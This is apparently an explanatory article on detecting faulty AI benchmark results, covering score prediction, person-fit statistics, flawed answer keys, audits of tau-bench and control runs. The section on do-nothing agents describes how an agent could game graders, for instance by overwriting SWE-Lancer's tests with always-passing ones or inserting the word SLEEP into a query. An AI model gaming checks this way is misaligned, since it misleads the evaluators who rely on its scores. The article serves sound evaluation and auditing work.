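Early attempts to predict scores used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. According to Ho and colleagues, Owen (2024) found in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* that compute predicts benchmark scores moderately well. Forecasts were especially hard before models had reached the steep part of the curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the published scores of existing models to avoid costly training experiments. They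 reduced scores on a set of standard benchmarks to a few underlying capabilities, which rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute within some families of models. They then used these capabilities to predict performance on other tasks. Their method requires scores on the same set of benchmarks for every model, and evaluators often don't have these scores for recent models.

Ho and colleagues' formula can use whatever scores are available. They tested it with ten-fold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the data at a time and predicts it from the rest. They report a mean squared error of 0.0098 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a root-mean-square error of about 10 percentage points. They also tested whether capability predicts a model's time horizon, using about 60% of the models to fit the relationship and the others to check it. Capability explained 85% of the variation in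 the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. Evaluators predicting an unfamiliar score should therefore combine several benchmarks if they can.

The largest recent test is Zeng and Papailiopoulos' study of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 known scores as of May 2026. Their method, BenchPress, gives each model an overall level and each benchmark an average, much as the formula does, then corrects for two further patterns in the scores. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from everything else. Half the predictions were off by less than 4.6 points, the median error. In a normal distribution, the median error is about two-thirds of the standard deviation, so this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points.

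Predicting a new model's scores is harder, because the available data were collected before its release. To simulate this, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 and predicted each one's scores using data from older models and one, five or ten of its own scores. The median error for a typical model was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

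The last figure is too optimistic for unknown scores, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each revealed score as a prediction with an error of zero. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the data. With ten revealed, nearly half its errors were zero by definition, and its median error was 0.5 points. The zeros matter least for the three models with more than 60 scores. With ten revealed, the median error was 4.2 points for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An error of four to six points is probably more realistic for an unknown score.

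Scores on benchmarks for AI agents are similarly predictable. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), researchers again hid half of each model's scores and found that they could predict one benchmark's scores from another's to within 6.3 percentage points.

The choice of prediction error makes a large difference to the worked example:

| Basis of the prediction | Standard deviation of its error | Expected range | Distance of 85% from the prediction |
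|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 6 points | 49 to 76% | 3.3 deviations |
| Half of the model's other scores | 7 points | 47 to 78% | 2.9 deviations |
| A single capability number | 10 points | 42 to 83% | 2.2 deviations |
| One other score | 14 points | 34 to 90% | 1.6 deviations |

An evaluator who knows only one other score for the model has no grounds for flagging 85%. Even the 3.3 deviations in the first row are less unusual than they seem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that prediction errors are heavy-tailed, so very large misses are more common than in a normal distribution. Misses of this size must therefore happen more often than once in a thousand runs, though the study does not give a frequency.

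Some predictions are more reliable than others. In the same study, errors were smaller for benchmarks with scores from many models and for models that resembled others in the data, and larger for weak models and for benchmarks with widely spread scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined these factors with a test of whether several prediction methods agreed. For the fifth of predictions that looked most reliable, the median error was only 1.8 points. An evaluator can copy part of this by predicting the score in two or three ways and widening the range if the results differ.

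The calculation can fail completely when there is very little data. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a test in which researchers held out about a tenth of the models at a time and predicted their scores. In one round, a benchmark had only two known scores, and a held-out model's score on it was 15 standard deviations above their average. That score could still be correct, because two scores can easily be close together by chance, which makes the standard deviation tiny and almost any third score seem extreme.

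### Models with specialities

Two models with the same overall capability may be good at different things. Ho and colleagues' formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers consider this weak evidence that the two developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concentrate on different abilities.

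The same pattern appears in other analyses. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Ho and colleagues remove general capability from the scores and describe the main remaining pattern as strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and maths, a profile common in Claude models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined four groups of models that had all taken the same benchmarks. A single factor explained 78 to 90% of the variation in scores, and adding a second raised this to between 91 and 98%. Their predictions for hidden scores were also most accurate with two factors. One possible explanation they mention for the second factor is that some models have had more training on the kind of task a benchmark contains.

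Specialities can change as developers release new models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models of most generations did better on software engineering than their general capability would suggest. But their shortfall in maths may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general level. An evaluator who assumed every Claude model was weak at maths would have expected too low a score from these two.

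One remedy is to estimate capability separately for each subject. Suppose the model in the worked example has a general capability of 155 but a maths capability of 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that such a model performs on maths benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general capability of 160, and less well on others. The expected score on the maths benchmark then rises from 62% to 73%. With the same prediction error of 6 points, 85% is only 1.8 standard deviations above the prediction, so the evaluator would not flag it.

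A subject estimate comes from fewer scores, however, so its error is probably larger. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for a general estimate but only two for a single subject. If one of those two is inflated, perhaps because the benchmark's items leaked into the training data, an evaluator could mistake the inflation for real strength in that subject.

### Keeping the expectation independent

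An expected score is a useful check only if it was calculated without the run being checked. That run can easily be included by accident, because the formula's numbers come from fitting all the scores together. Epoch AI notes that a model's value may shift slightly as new results arrive, even when its own scores have not changed. The shift is much larger when the new result is the model's own and the model has few other results.

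Suppose the model in the worked example has only three earlier scores, all 62% on benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope. If the evaluator refits the model's capability to those scores and the surprising 85%, the expected score becomes the average of all four, 68%. The gap then shrinks from 23 points to 17, or from 3.3 standard deviations to 2.5. It shrinks only because the suspect score was used to calculate the expected score it is being checked against, so she should leave it out of the calculation.

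Leaving out one score is not enough if the others share its faults. If the evaluator's harness cuts off long responses on every benchmark, all the model's scores will be too low. Her estimate of its capability will then be too low as well, and the next faulty score will match her prediction. A better estimate would use results that other people obtained with different software. Even then, the same leaked items may have inflated several of those results. Public scores also come from less varied sources than they appear to, since about four in five of the scores in Zeng and Papailiopoulos' collection come from material that model developers published.

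Using a language model to forecast scores raises a similar difficulty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt named the models and benchmarks. Without the names it was 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's error on the same scores. The names may have helped GPT-5.5 use background information about the models, but it may also have memorised the published results. If it did, an evaluator who treated its forecast as independent evidence would be counting the developer's figure twice.

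The evaluator also needs to write down the expectation before the run. Once she knows the result, she may be tempted to widen the range, or she could choose whichever of several defensible predictions fits. For example, a score of 85% is clearly out of line with the model's general capability but unremarkable given its capability in maths. Either basis may be reasonable, but she has to choose between them before she sees the score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took a similar precaution in their test on new models, selecting the models by release date and number of available scores before looking at any prediction errors.

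For the worked example, her note might give the exact version of the model, the capability of 155, the difficulty and slope, the date she copied these values from the index, the prediction error of 6 points, the plan to run 200 random items, and the resulting range of 49 to 76%. The date matters because the published values change. If she looks the model up again a month later, its capability estimate may already be partly based on the score she was trying to check.

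## Unlikely patterns across questions and models

In the worked example, a run could score exactly the expected 62% and still be suspicious because of which questions the model got right. Suppose the evaluator knows roughly how hard each question is, and expects the model to get 85 of the 100 easiest questions right and 39 of the 100 hardest, for a total of 124 out of 200, or 62%. If the model instead gets 60 of the easy questions and 64 of the hard ones right, the total is still 124, but the easy result is about seven standard deviations below what was expected and the hard result about five above.

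An overall score can look plausible because two faults cancel out. The grader might reject correct answers to the simple questions because the model writes "$7.00" where the key has "$7", while the answers to many of the hard questions have leaked. The evaluator can notice this only if she has the result for each question. With results from many models, she can also check whether the models that get a particular question right are the ones that do well on the rest of the benchmark.

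### Person-fit statistics

In educational testing, "person fit" means how well a test-taker's answers match the difficulty of the questions. The simplest measure is the number of Guttman errors, which are pairs of questions where the test-taker gets the harder one right and the easier one wrong.

For example, a model might have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on five questions. If it gets the first three right and the last two wrong (1,1,1,0,0), there are no Guttman errors. If it gets the first two wrong and the last three right (0,0,1,1,1), each of the two wrong answers forms a pair with each of the three right answers to harder questions, which gives six errors, the most possible with three right answers.

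This count gives every pair the same weight, although it is much stranger to miss the first question and get the last one right than to swap the two in the middle. The lz statistic uses the probabilities themselves. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, credits it to Drasgow and colleagues (1985) and gives the definition

lz = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

Here l is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability of getting exactly these right and wrong answers. E(l) and Var(l) are the mean and variance of l over all the answers the model might have given. A question with success probability *p* adds *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) to the mean and *p*(1 − *p*)[ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]² to the variance. For the five questions, the mean is −2.43 and the variance is 1.37.

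| | Answers 1,1,1,0,0 | Answers 0,0,1,1,1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 3 | 3 |
| Guttman errors | 0 | 6 |
| Probability of these answers | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.272 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.00036 |
| l | −1.30 | −7.93 |
| l − E(l) | +1.13 | −5.49 |
| lz | +0.97 | −4.70 |

The total of three right answers is unremarkable because it is close to the expected 2.7. But among runs with that total, about 64% would show the first pattern and only about one in 1,200 would show the second.

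Five questions are too few for real use. On a long test, lz roughly follows a standard normal distribution when a model behaves as expected, so a cutoff of −1.96 will flag about 2.5% of sound runs. With these five questions, lz can't exceed the +0.97 in the table, and 6.3% of sound runs would fall below −1.96. The 200-question run described above has an lz of about −8.3, which is far too low to be explained by error in the approximation.

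An evaluator can calculate the success probabilities by applying a formula like the one for expected scores to single questions, but the formula requires an estimate of the model's ability. Sinharay explains that if the evaluator estimates the ability from the same answers being checked, lz varies less than a standard normal distribution, even on long tests, so the usual cut-off flags too few cases.

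The effect can be large. If a model has a 95% chance on half the questions of a long test and a 70% chance on the other half, and all the questions have the same slope, Sinharay's variance formula gives lz a standard deviation of about 0.55 instead of 1. A value of −1.96 is then 3.6 standard deviations below the mean, so the evaluator would flag about one sound run in 5,400 instead of one in 40, and would miss many faulty runs. A corrected version, lz*, based on work by Snijders (2001), divides by the right standard deviation. The evaluator could also estimate the ability from the model's results on other benchmarks, though any error in that estimate would affect lz.

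Testing organisations use person-fit statistics to look for cheating, and researchers use them to find careless answers to surveys. So far, few researchers have applied them to language models. In one such study, *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 1,100 multiple-choice questions from three medical benchmarks, 100 in each of 11 topics. They kept the 645 questions that seemed to measure a single ability within their topic, then calculated Zh, a standardised log-likelihood like lz, for each model and topic.

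Zh values below −1.96 occurred at every level of accuracy, so nobody could have found these cases from the scores alone, but they were more common among weak models. When a weak model got three or more very hard questions right in a topic (questions that fewer than 20% of the models could answer), its Zh was usually below the cut-off. Luo and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to question format, but guessing is a simpler explanation. Their formula gives a weak model almost no chance on a very hard question, but a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a few lucky guesses would look like misfit.

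A model that really does specialise in some topics can also get a low lz, because the calculation assumes a single ability. Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by treating each topic separately. An evaluator who finds a low lz on a mixed benchmark should do the same before looking for a fault.

### Questions that stronger models fail

A capable model should be more likely than a weak one to answer any sound question correctly. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on a benchmark, and only two of them answer a certain question correctly. If these are the two best models, the correlation between success on this question and total score is +0.87, and the question is probably just hard. If they are the two worst models, the correlation is −0.87. The success rate is 40% in both cases, but only the second gives much reason to suspect that the question is flawed.

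Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to search for faulty questions. They start from the assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score contains all the information about its ability. They prove that, if this is true, a single ability underlies all the questions and none of the following statistics should be negative:

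- **Item-total correlation** is the correlation in the example above, between models' results on one question and their total scores.
- **Tetrachoric correlation** measures whether models that get one question right also tend to get another right. It treats each right or wrong answer as the visible result of a continuous, normally distributed quantity that either reaches a threshold or doesn't. Truong and colleagues average it over all the other questions.
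- **Item scalability** adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with the variation expected from chance.

Real benchmarks usually involve more than one ability. Truong and colleagues show that this doesn't have to produce negative values if the abilities tend to go together and having more of any of them never lowers a model's score. Some faulty questions violate the second condition. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses heavy slang to request a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who works in technology. The prompt tests whether a model will produce a negative stereotype of a woman, but models that don't know the slang write about actual birds and get better marks.

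The researchers took existing results from HELM, a public leaderboard, for nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 90 | 997 |
| MMLU High School Math | Mathematics | 79 | 271 |
| AIR-Bench | Safety | 41 | 5,693 |
| ThaiExam | Thai school and investment exams | 40 | 560 |
| MedQA | Medical board exams | 91 | 998 |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | Medicine | 79 | 252 |
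| MMLU Professional Medicine | Medicine | 79 | 261 |
| OpenbookQA | Common sense | 91 | 500 |
| MMLU, five other subjects | Chemistry, econometrics, computer security, algebra, US foreign policy | 79 | 565 |

For each benchmark, the researchers used tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious questions for review. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and one of AIR-Bench's authors. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they found serious flaws in 42 of the 50 questions (84%). Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, but in the paper it is the highest result for any single benchmark.

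The 84% also applies only to flagged questions, so it doesn't measure how many faulty ones the method missed. GSM8K allows a partial check, because earlier reviewers had already marked 88 of its 997 questions as invalid. All three statistics found these sooner than two simpler measures of disagreement between models, but none of them found all 88. The new review also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier one had missed.

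Some of the faults are mistakes in the answer key. One GSM8K question asks how much four girls raised in total. The correct amounts are $750, $430, $700 and $300, which add up to $2,180, but the key has $2,280. Other faults are in the grading. A question about popsicles and ice cream bars has the answer $7, but the grader rejected "$7.00".

Faulty grading may be a bigger problem than faulty questions. Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid. By their percentages, 28 of these had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key. Most of the faults therefore came from the grading software that HELM used, and an evaluator could avoid them by running the same questions with a better grader. Faults like these can change rankings. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the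 top after an earlier revision of the benchmark.

An evaluator with only one new model can't calculate any of these statistics and has to rely on published results for each question. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The method became more accurate as they added models and as the models became more varied. Many language models have similar training data and make the same mistakes, so 80 of them provide less evidence than 80 students would.

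### Hard questions and wrong keys

A question that almost every model fails may be faulty or merely hard. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, try to separate the two with an extended ability formula:

chance of matching the key = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty and *a* its slope. The new terms are a floor, *c*, which allows for guessing, and a ceiling, *d*, which is the chance that an extremely capable model will match the key. The formula is fitted to each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. The ceiling of 1 fits better when a question is hard but its key is correct, because the best models begin to match the key. If the key is wrong, more capable models match it less often, so the ceiling of 0 fits better.

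They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, drawing on the judgements of several strong models, labelled 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions as having wrong answer keys. The figure therefore measures agreement with other models more than with human experts.

A much simpler method did nearly as well as fitting curves. When Land and Bikel ranked questions by how often the ten best models disagreed with the key, 91.5% of the top 200 were wrong. The share fell to 73.5% when they counted all the models equally. An evaluator without time to fit curves can therefore get most of the benefit by checking the questions the best models fail.

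Wrong answer keys can also help identify a suspicious model, because a model that works out the right answer should be marked wrong on these questions. Land and Bikel found that most reward models, which rate the responses of other models during training, matched the wrong keys 38% of the time. One, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched them 78% of the time. It may have seen the benchmark questions in its training data, which came from a large collection of public datasets, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel say the answers alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

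Strong models may also do badly on sound questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes a grammar test with two possible answers per question. Its creators chose sentences that at least two models on a fixed panel had gotten wrong. The average correlation between a model's answers and the correct ones ranged from 0.36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to −0.34 for Qwen 3-235B, where guessing would give about zero. The creators checked that their software had read Qwen's answers correctly. Qwen was not on the panel, but it tended to make the same mistakes as the panel models, so the selection lowered its score too. An evaluator who finds an inverted pattern should therefore find out how the questions were chosen before concluding that the answer key is wrong.

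### The τ-bench Airline study

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, but each task has more parts that can go wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the 50-task airline section of τ-bench. In each task, the agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model. The agent looks up and changes bookings in a database, and it has to follow the airline's written policy. An answer key lists the actions the agent should take.

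The usual score for this benchmark is pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose five of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose five of the *n* runs. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score only 0.8⁵, or 33%.

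Kirgis and colleagues had results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all the agents, and for tasks on which more capable agents failed relatively more often. They used what they found to write instructions for two automated reviewers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to decide whether a failed run was the agent's fault. The reviewers could attribute a failure to the task only if the agent had complied with the policy and had reasonably done what the customer wanted. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

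They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine tasks, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Some keys required the agent to cancel a booking although the customer had no reason that the policy accepted.
- Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions. In one, the instructions did not specify which booking the customer wanted to cancel.
- Eight tasks had database or grading errors. In one, the tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the cabin.

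The first kind of fault could easily make better agents score lower. An agent that applies the policy carefully will refuse the cancellation and fail, while one that gives in to the customer may pass.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the set of 50 raised the 13 models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models therefore averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, since (1.6 + 40.0)/2 = 20.8. Removing 25 sound tasks that were too hard for every agent would have had the same effect, so the evidence of faults comes from the manual review rather than the rise in score. The study doesn't measure how well the two starting patterns work on their own, because the researchers checked all 50 tasks whether or not they fitted either pattern.

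How far can one trust the manual review? A team at Amazon had audited the same tasks separately, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. They compared their list with Amazon's and with those of the two automated reviewers:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Of these, also on the manual list of 25 | Same verdict as the manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 41 of 50 |
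| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 36 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 40 of 50 |

The manual review flagged half of the 50 tasks, so a reviewer who flagged tasks at random would agree with it on about 25. All three did much better than that, but even the two human teams disagreed on nine tasks. Another team would probably have reported a somewhat different number of faults.

The automated reviewers missed few faulty tasks but flagged many that the researchers considered sound, 12 in GPT-5's case and nine in Claude's. The true number of misses may be higher, because the researchers did their manual check after they had the automated results and could have been influenced by them. Claude also flagged all 24 tasks on Amazon's list, a comparison that avoids this problem. These results suggest that an evaluator could use such a model to shorten the list of tasks to check, but should not remove a task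 only because the model flagged it.

Even on the 25 sound tasks, models with similar scores could behave differently. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for an exception to the policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, although the two had roughly the same pass^5.

### Orderings between scores

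Some patterns are impossible rather than unlikely. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it can't be lower than pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, so it can't be higher than pass@1. For a task with a 60% success rate and independent attempts, pass^5 is 8%, pass@1 is 60% and pass@5 is 99%. The same ordering holds for averages over many tasks.

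If a developer reports a pass@1 of 70% and a pass@5 of 66% from the same runs, one of the figures must be wrong. If the figures come from separate runs, sampling error or a change in settings could explain the difference. Several other orderings are just as strict:

- An overall average lies between the lowest and highest subject scores.
- A grader that accepts everything another grader accepts, and more besides, can't give a lower score to the same responses.
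- An 80% time horizon can't be longer than a 50% time horizon if both come from the same curve and success on that curve falls with task length.

Other orderings usually hold but have legitimate exceptions. For example, taking the most common of five answers generally helps, but if a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, it lowers the chance of success to 32%.

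Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI agents. But a task may take a person three hours only because it is repetitive, and an agent can write a short program to do it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks that take people under an hour and 75% of longer ones. With 20 tasks in each group, the difference is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each group, it is more than four standard errors, and the evaluator should look for shortcuts in the long tasks, faults in the short ones or mistakes in the human timings.

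Small reversals are common even when the difficulty ratings come from models' own results. Luo and colleagues sorted their medical questions into tiers by estimated difficulty and looked for models that did better on a harder tier than on the next easier one. At least 30 of the 71 models did so for at least one pair of tiers, though some of the differences round to 0.0 percentage points. Among the best models, codex-mini had the largest reversal, with 88.5% of the extremely easy questions right and 98.1% of the easy ones. Luo and colleagues interpret such reversals as a sign that a model responds to the surface format of a question. But they also counted any answer in the wrong format as a failure, so an evaluator who saw this result should first check whether codex-mini's extra misses were wrong answers or right ones that the software could not read.

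## Control runs and altered tests

An evaluator who suspects that her software can't read a model's answers can give it answers that she knows are right. If the grader rejects them, the fault is in the evaluation and not in the model. This is a control run, a run whose correct result she knows in advance. Unlike an expected range, it doesn't depend on an estimate of how capable the model is. Four kinds are useful on most benchmarks:

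| Control run | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Zero on every task that calls for action or an answer | The grader accepts empty or unchanged output |
| The reference solution | 100% | Some tasks are broken, or the grader rejects correct work |
| Questions with essential content removed | The score from guessing | The remaining text gives the answer away, or the model remembers it |
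| A model with a well-established score | That score, give or take a few points | The prompt, settings, harness or grader has a fault that probably affects other models too |

The evaluator can also change something that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, and see whether the score moves.

### Agents that do nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for agent benchmarks and apply it to ten popular ones. Their best-known result concerns the airline tasks of τ-bench, where some simulated customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, recognise the problem and leave the database alone. But the grader only checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses passes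 these tasks too. That agent passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

The comparison is even worse on pass^5, which requires five successes out of five. A do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^5 is also 38%. The 13 models in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues averaged 20.8%, so the do-nothing agent would have beaten their average if the audit used the same tasks and grading.

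It is better to report scores on the impossible tasks and the other tasks separately than to subtract 38 points from every score. A real agent can fail the impossible tasks by giving in to the customer, so a pass on them may reflect good judgement. Suppose two agents each pass 25 of the 50 tasks. The first passes all 19 impossible tasks and 6 of the other 31 (19%), and the second passes 6 impossible tasks and 19 of the other 31 (61%). Only the second agent is much use to a customer with a legitimate request.

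Running a do-nothing agent reveals only faults that give credit for inaction. Such an agent would score zero on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work. The tests are in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent can overwrite without knowing the password. It can replace every test with one that always passes, such as a check that 1 equals 1.

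To find such faults, the evaluator needs controls that do something useless or forbidden. One is an agent that prints the entire database. It passes on 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, because the grader for those tasks searches the agent's reply for certain text from the database. Another control is a harmless database query containing the word SLEEP, which would have exposed a fault in CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites. For one kind of attack, the agent must make the database pause by getting it to execute a SLEEP command, but the grader only looked for the word in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that the fault inflated performance by 32.5%.

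### Correct answers and deliberately wrong ones

The reference solution is the answer or program that the benchmark's author considers correct. It should always pass, and Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver that runs it on every task. If it fails, evaluators can't draw conclusions from a model's failure on that task until someone fixes the task.

A reference solution that passed when the benchmark came out may fail later. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to these sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, because the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed. They estimate that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. This is the largest effect the fault could have had,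 since 28% of the section's tasks were broken.

Submitting the reference solution unchanged is a weak test of a grader, because even a grader that compares text character by character will accept an exact copy. The evaluator should also try the same answer in other forms, such as 1/2 for 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic graders, mostly from research that uses them to train models. In one audit, four configurations of widely used maths graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Differences in spacing and punctuation caused nearly all of one configuration's failures.

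The evaluator should then submit answers that she knows are wrong. The same audit found a grader that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, which is what a tolerance of 0.01% would allow. In another study in the survey, researchers searched for incorrect program repairs that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified and found one for 28.5% of the tasks they sampled. Language models used as graders can be even more lenient. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol, or an opening phrase with no answer after it, 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

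A task may also be unfair even if its reference solution passes. In the "get_annotation" problem from SWE-bench Verified, for example, the original fix passes because it uses the name that the tests require. To detect this, the evaluator needs a second correct solution, preferably written by someone who has not seen the first.

### Questions with the essentials missing

If an evaluator hides the question and shows only the four options, a model should get about 25% right. If it gets 45%, the options may reveal the answer, perhaps because the correct one is usually the longest. The model may also have memorized the options and the correct answer during training.

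In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an altered version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. In one sentence from the original challenge, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The model must decide whether "it" means the tree or the roof. Because people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, a model can choose correctly from word associations alone. In 2021, researchers turned such sentences into nonsense and gave them to RoBERTa, an early language model. RoBERTa still matched the expected answers at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

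In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) used a program too simple to have the abilities being tested. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.) For each of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, logic and moral judgement, they trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, to predict the correct answer from simple features of the text, such as how often each word or pair of words occurred. They then tested it on questions it had not seen.

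The benchmarks had different numbers of options, so the researchers measured success with Cohen's κ, which allows for guessing:

κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

On a two-option benchmark, an accuracy of 60% gives κ = (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The classifier's κ was higher than this on several benchmarks, but close to zero or negative on others.

This shows that some of the benchmarks contain cues, but not that language models use them. The classifier learned the cues from hundreds or thousands of questions with their answers, whereas a model that had never seen the benchmark would have no way to know them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared how well 44 language models did on the questions the classifier got right and on those it got wrong. Some models did better on the first group, especially on benchmarks with strong cues, but with enough exceptions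 that the researchers call their findings inconclusive.

By 2025, researchers who removed part of a question were often testing whether the model had memorized the missing part, which was possible because models had been trained on so much of the internet.

### A model whose score is already known

An evaluator can run a familiar model through her set-up before testing a new one. If other people consistently measure 64% and she gets 49%, her set-up probably has a fault that will also lower the new model's score. This check is particularly important when researchers claim to have improved a model, because a starting score that is too low makes the improvement look larger.

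Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this comparison in 2025 for seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model answers practice problems, usually in mathematics, a program rewards some of the answers, and the model becomes more likely to give similar ones. The papers reported large gains, in some cases with hardly any correct answers to learn from. Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' starting scores with the model developers' published scores and with those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a standardised re-evaluation. Most of the papers had much lower starting scores, and in several cases even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in the other evaluations.

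One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 64.3% in the re-evaluation, and 63.6% and 64.8% in two other papers. All four used the same problems, so the choice of problems can't explain the gap of about 15 points. Chandak and colleagues suggest that such gaps have mundane causes, such as an unsuitable prompt format, a poor answer parser, the wrong temperature or too short a limit on responses.

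A reader raised a good objection in the comments on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the forum version of the post. A different harness might add 15 points to every score, before and after training alike, in which case the gain would be real. The two possibilities have very different consequences for the paper's main results:

| Reward during training | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
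|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 points | 14.2 points |
| Coin toss | 70.8% | 21.4 points | 6.5 points |

The last column assumes that training fixed whatever was lowering the starting score, so that the final scores are accurate. Running the trained and untrained models through the same reliable set-up would settle this. Chandak and colleagues replied that they would have liked to do so, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, which is a weaker conclusion than that the claims were wrong.

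The problem extends beyond these seven papers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gives another model, Qwen2.5-7B, a starting score of 4.82% on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues report a starting score of 41.6% for the same model. Measured from the lower score, a method that only taught the model to format its answers correctly could appear to add more than 35 points.

### Gains from random rewards

The last row of the table above is odd whichever gain is right, because a random reward contains no information about mathematics. Training with random rewards is a control run, equivalent to testing a do-nothing agent. It should not raise the score. If it does, a gain from another reward is not good evidence that the model learned from that reward.

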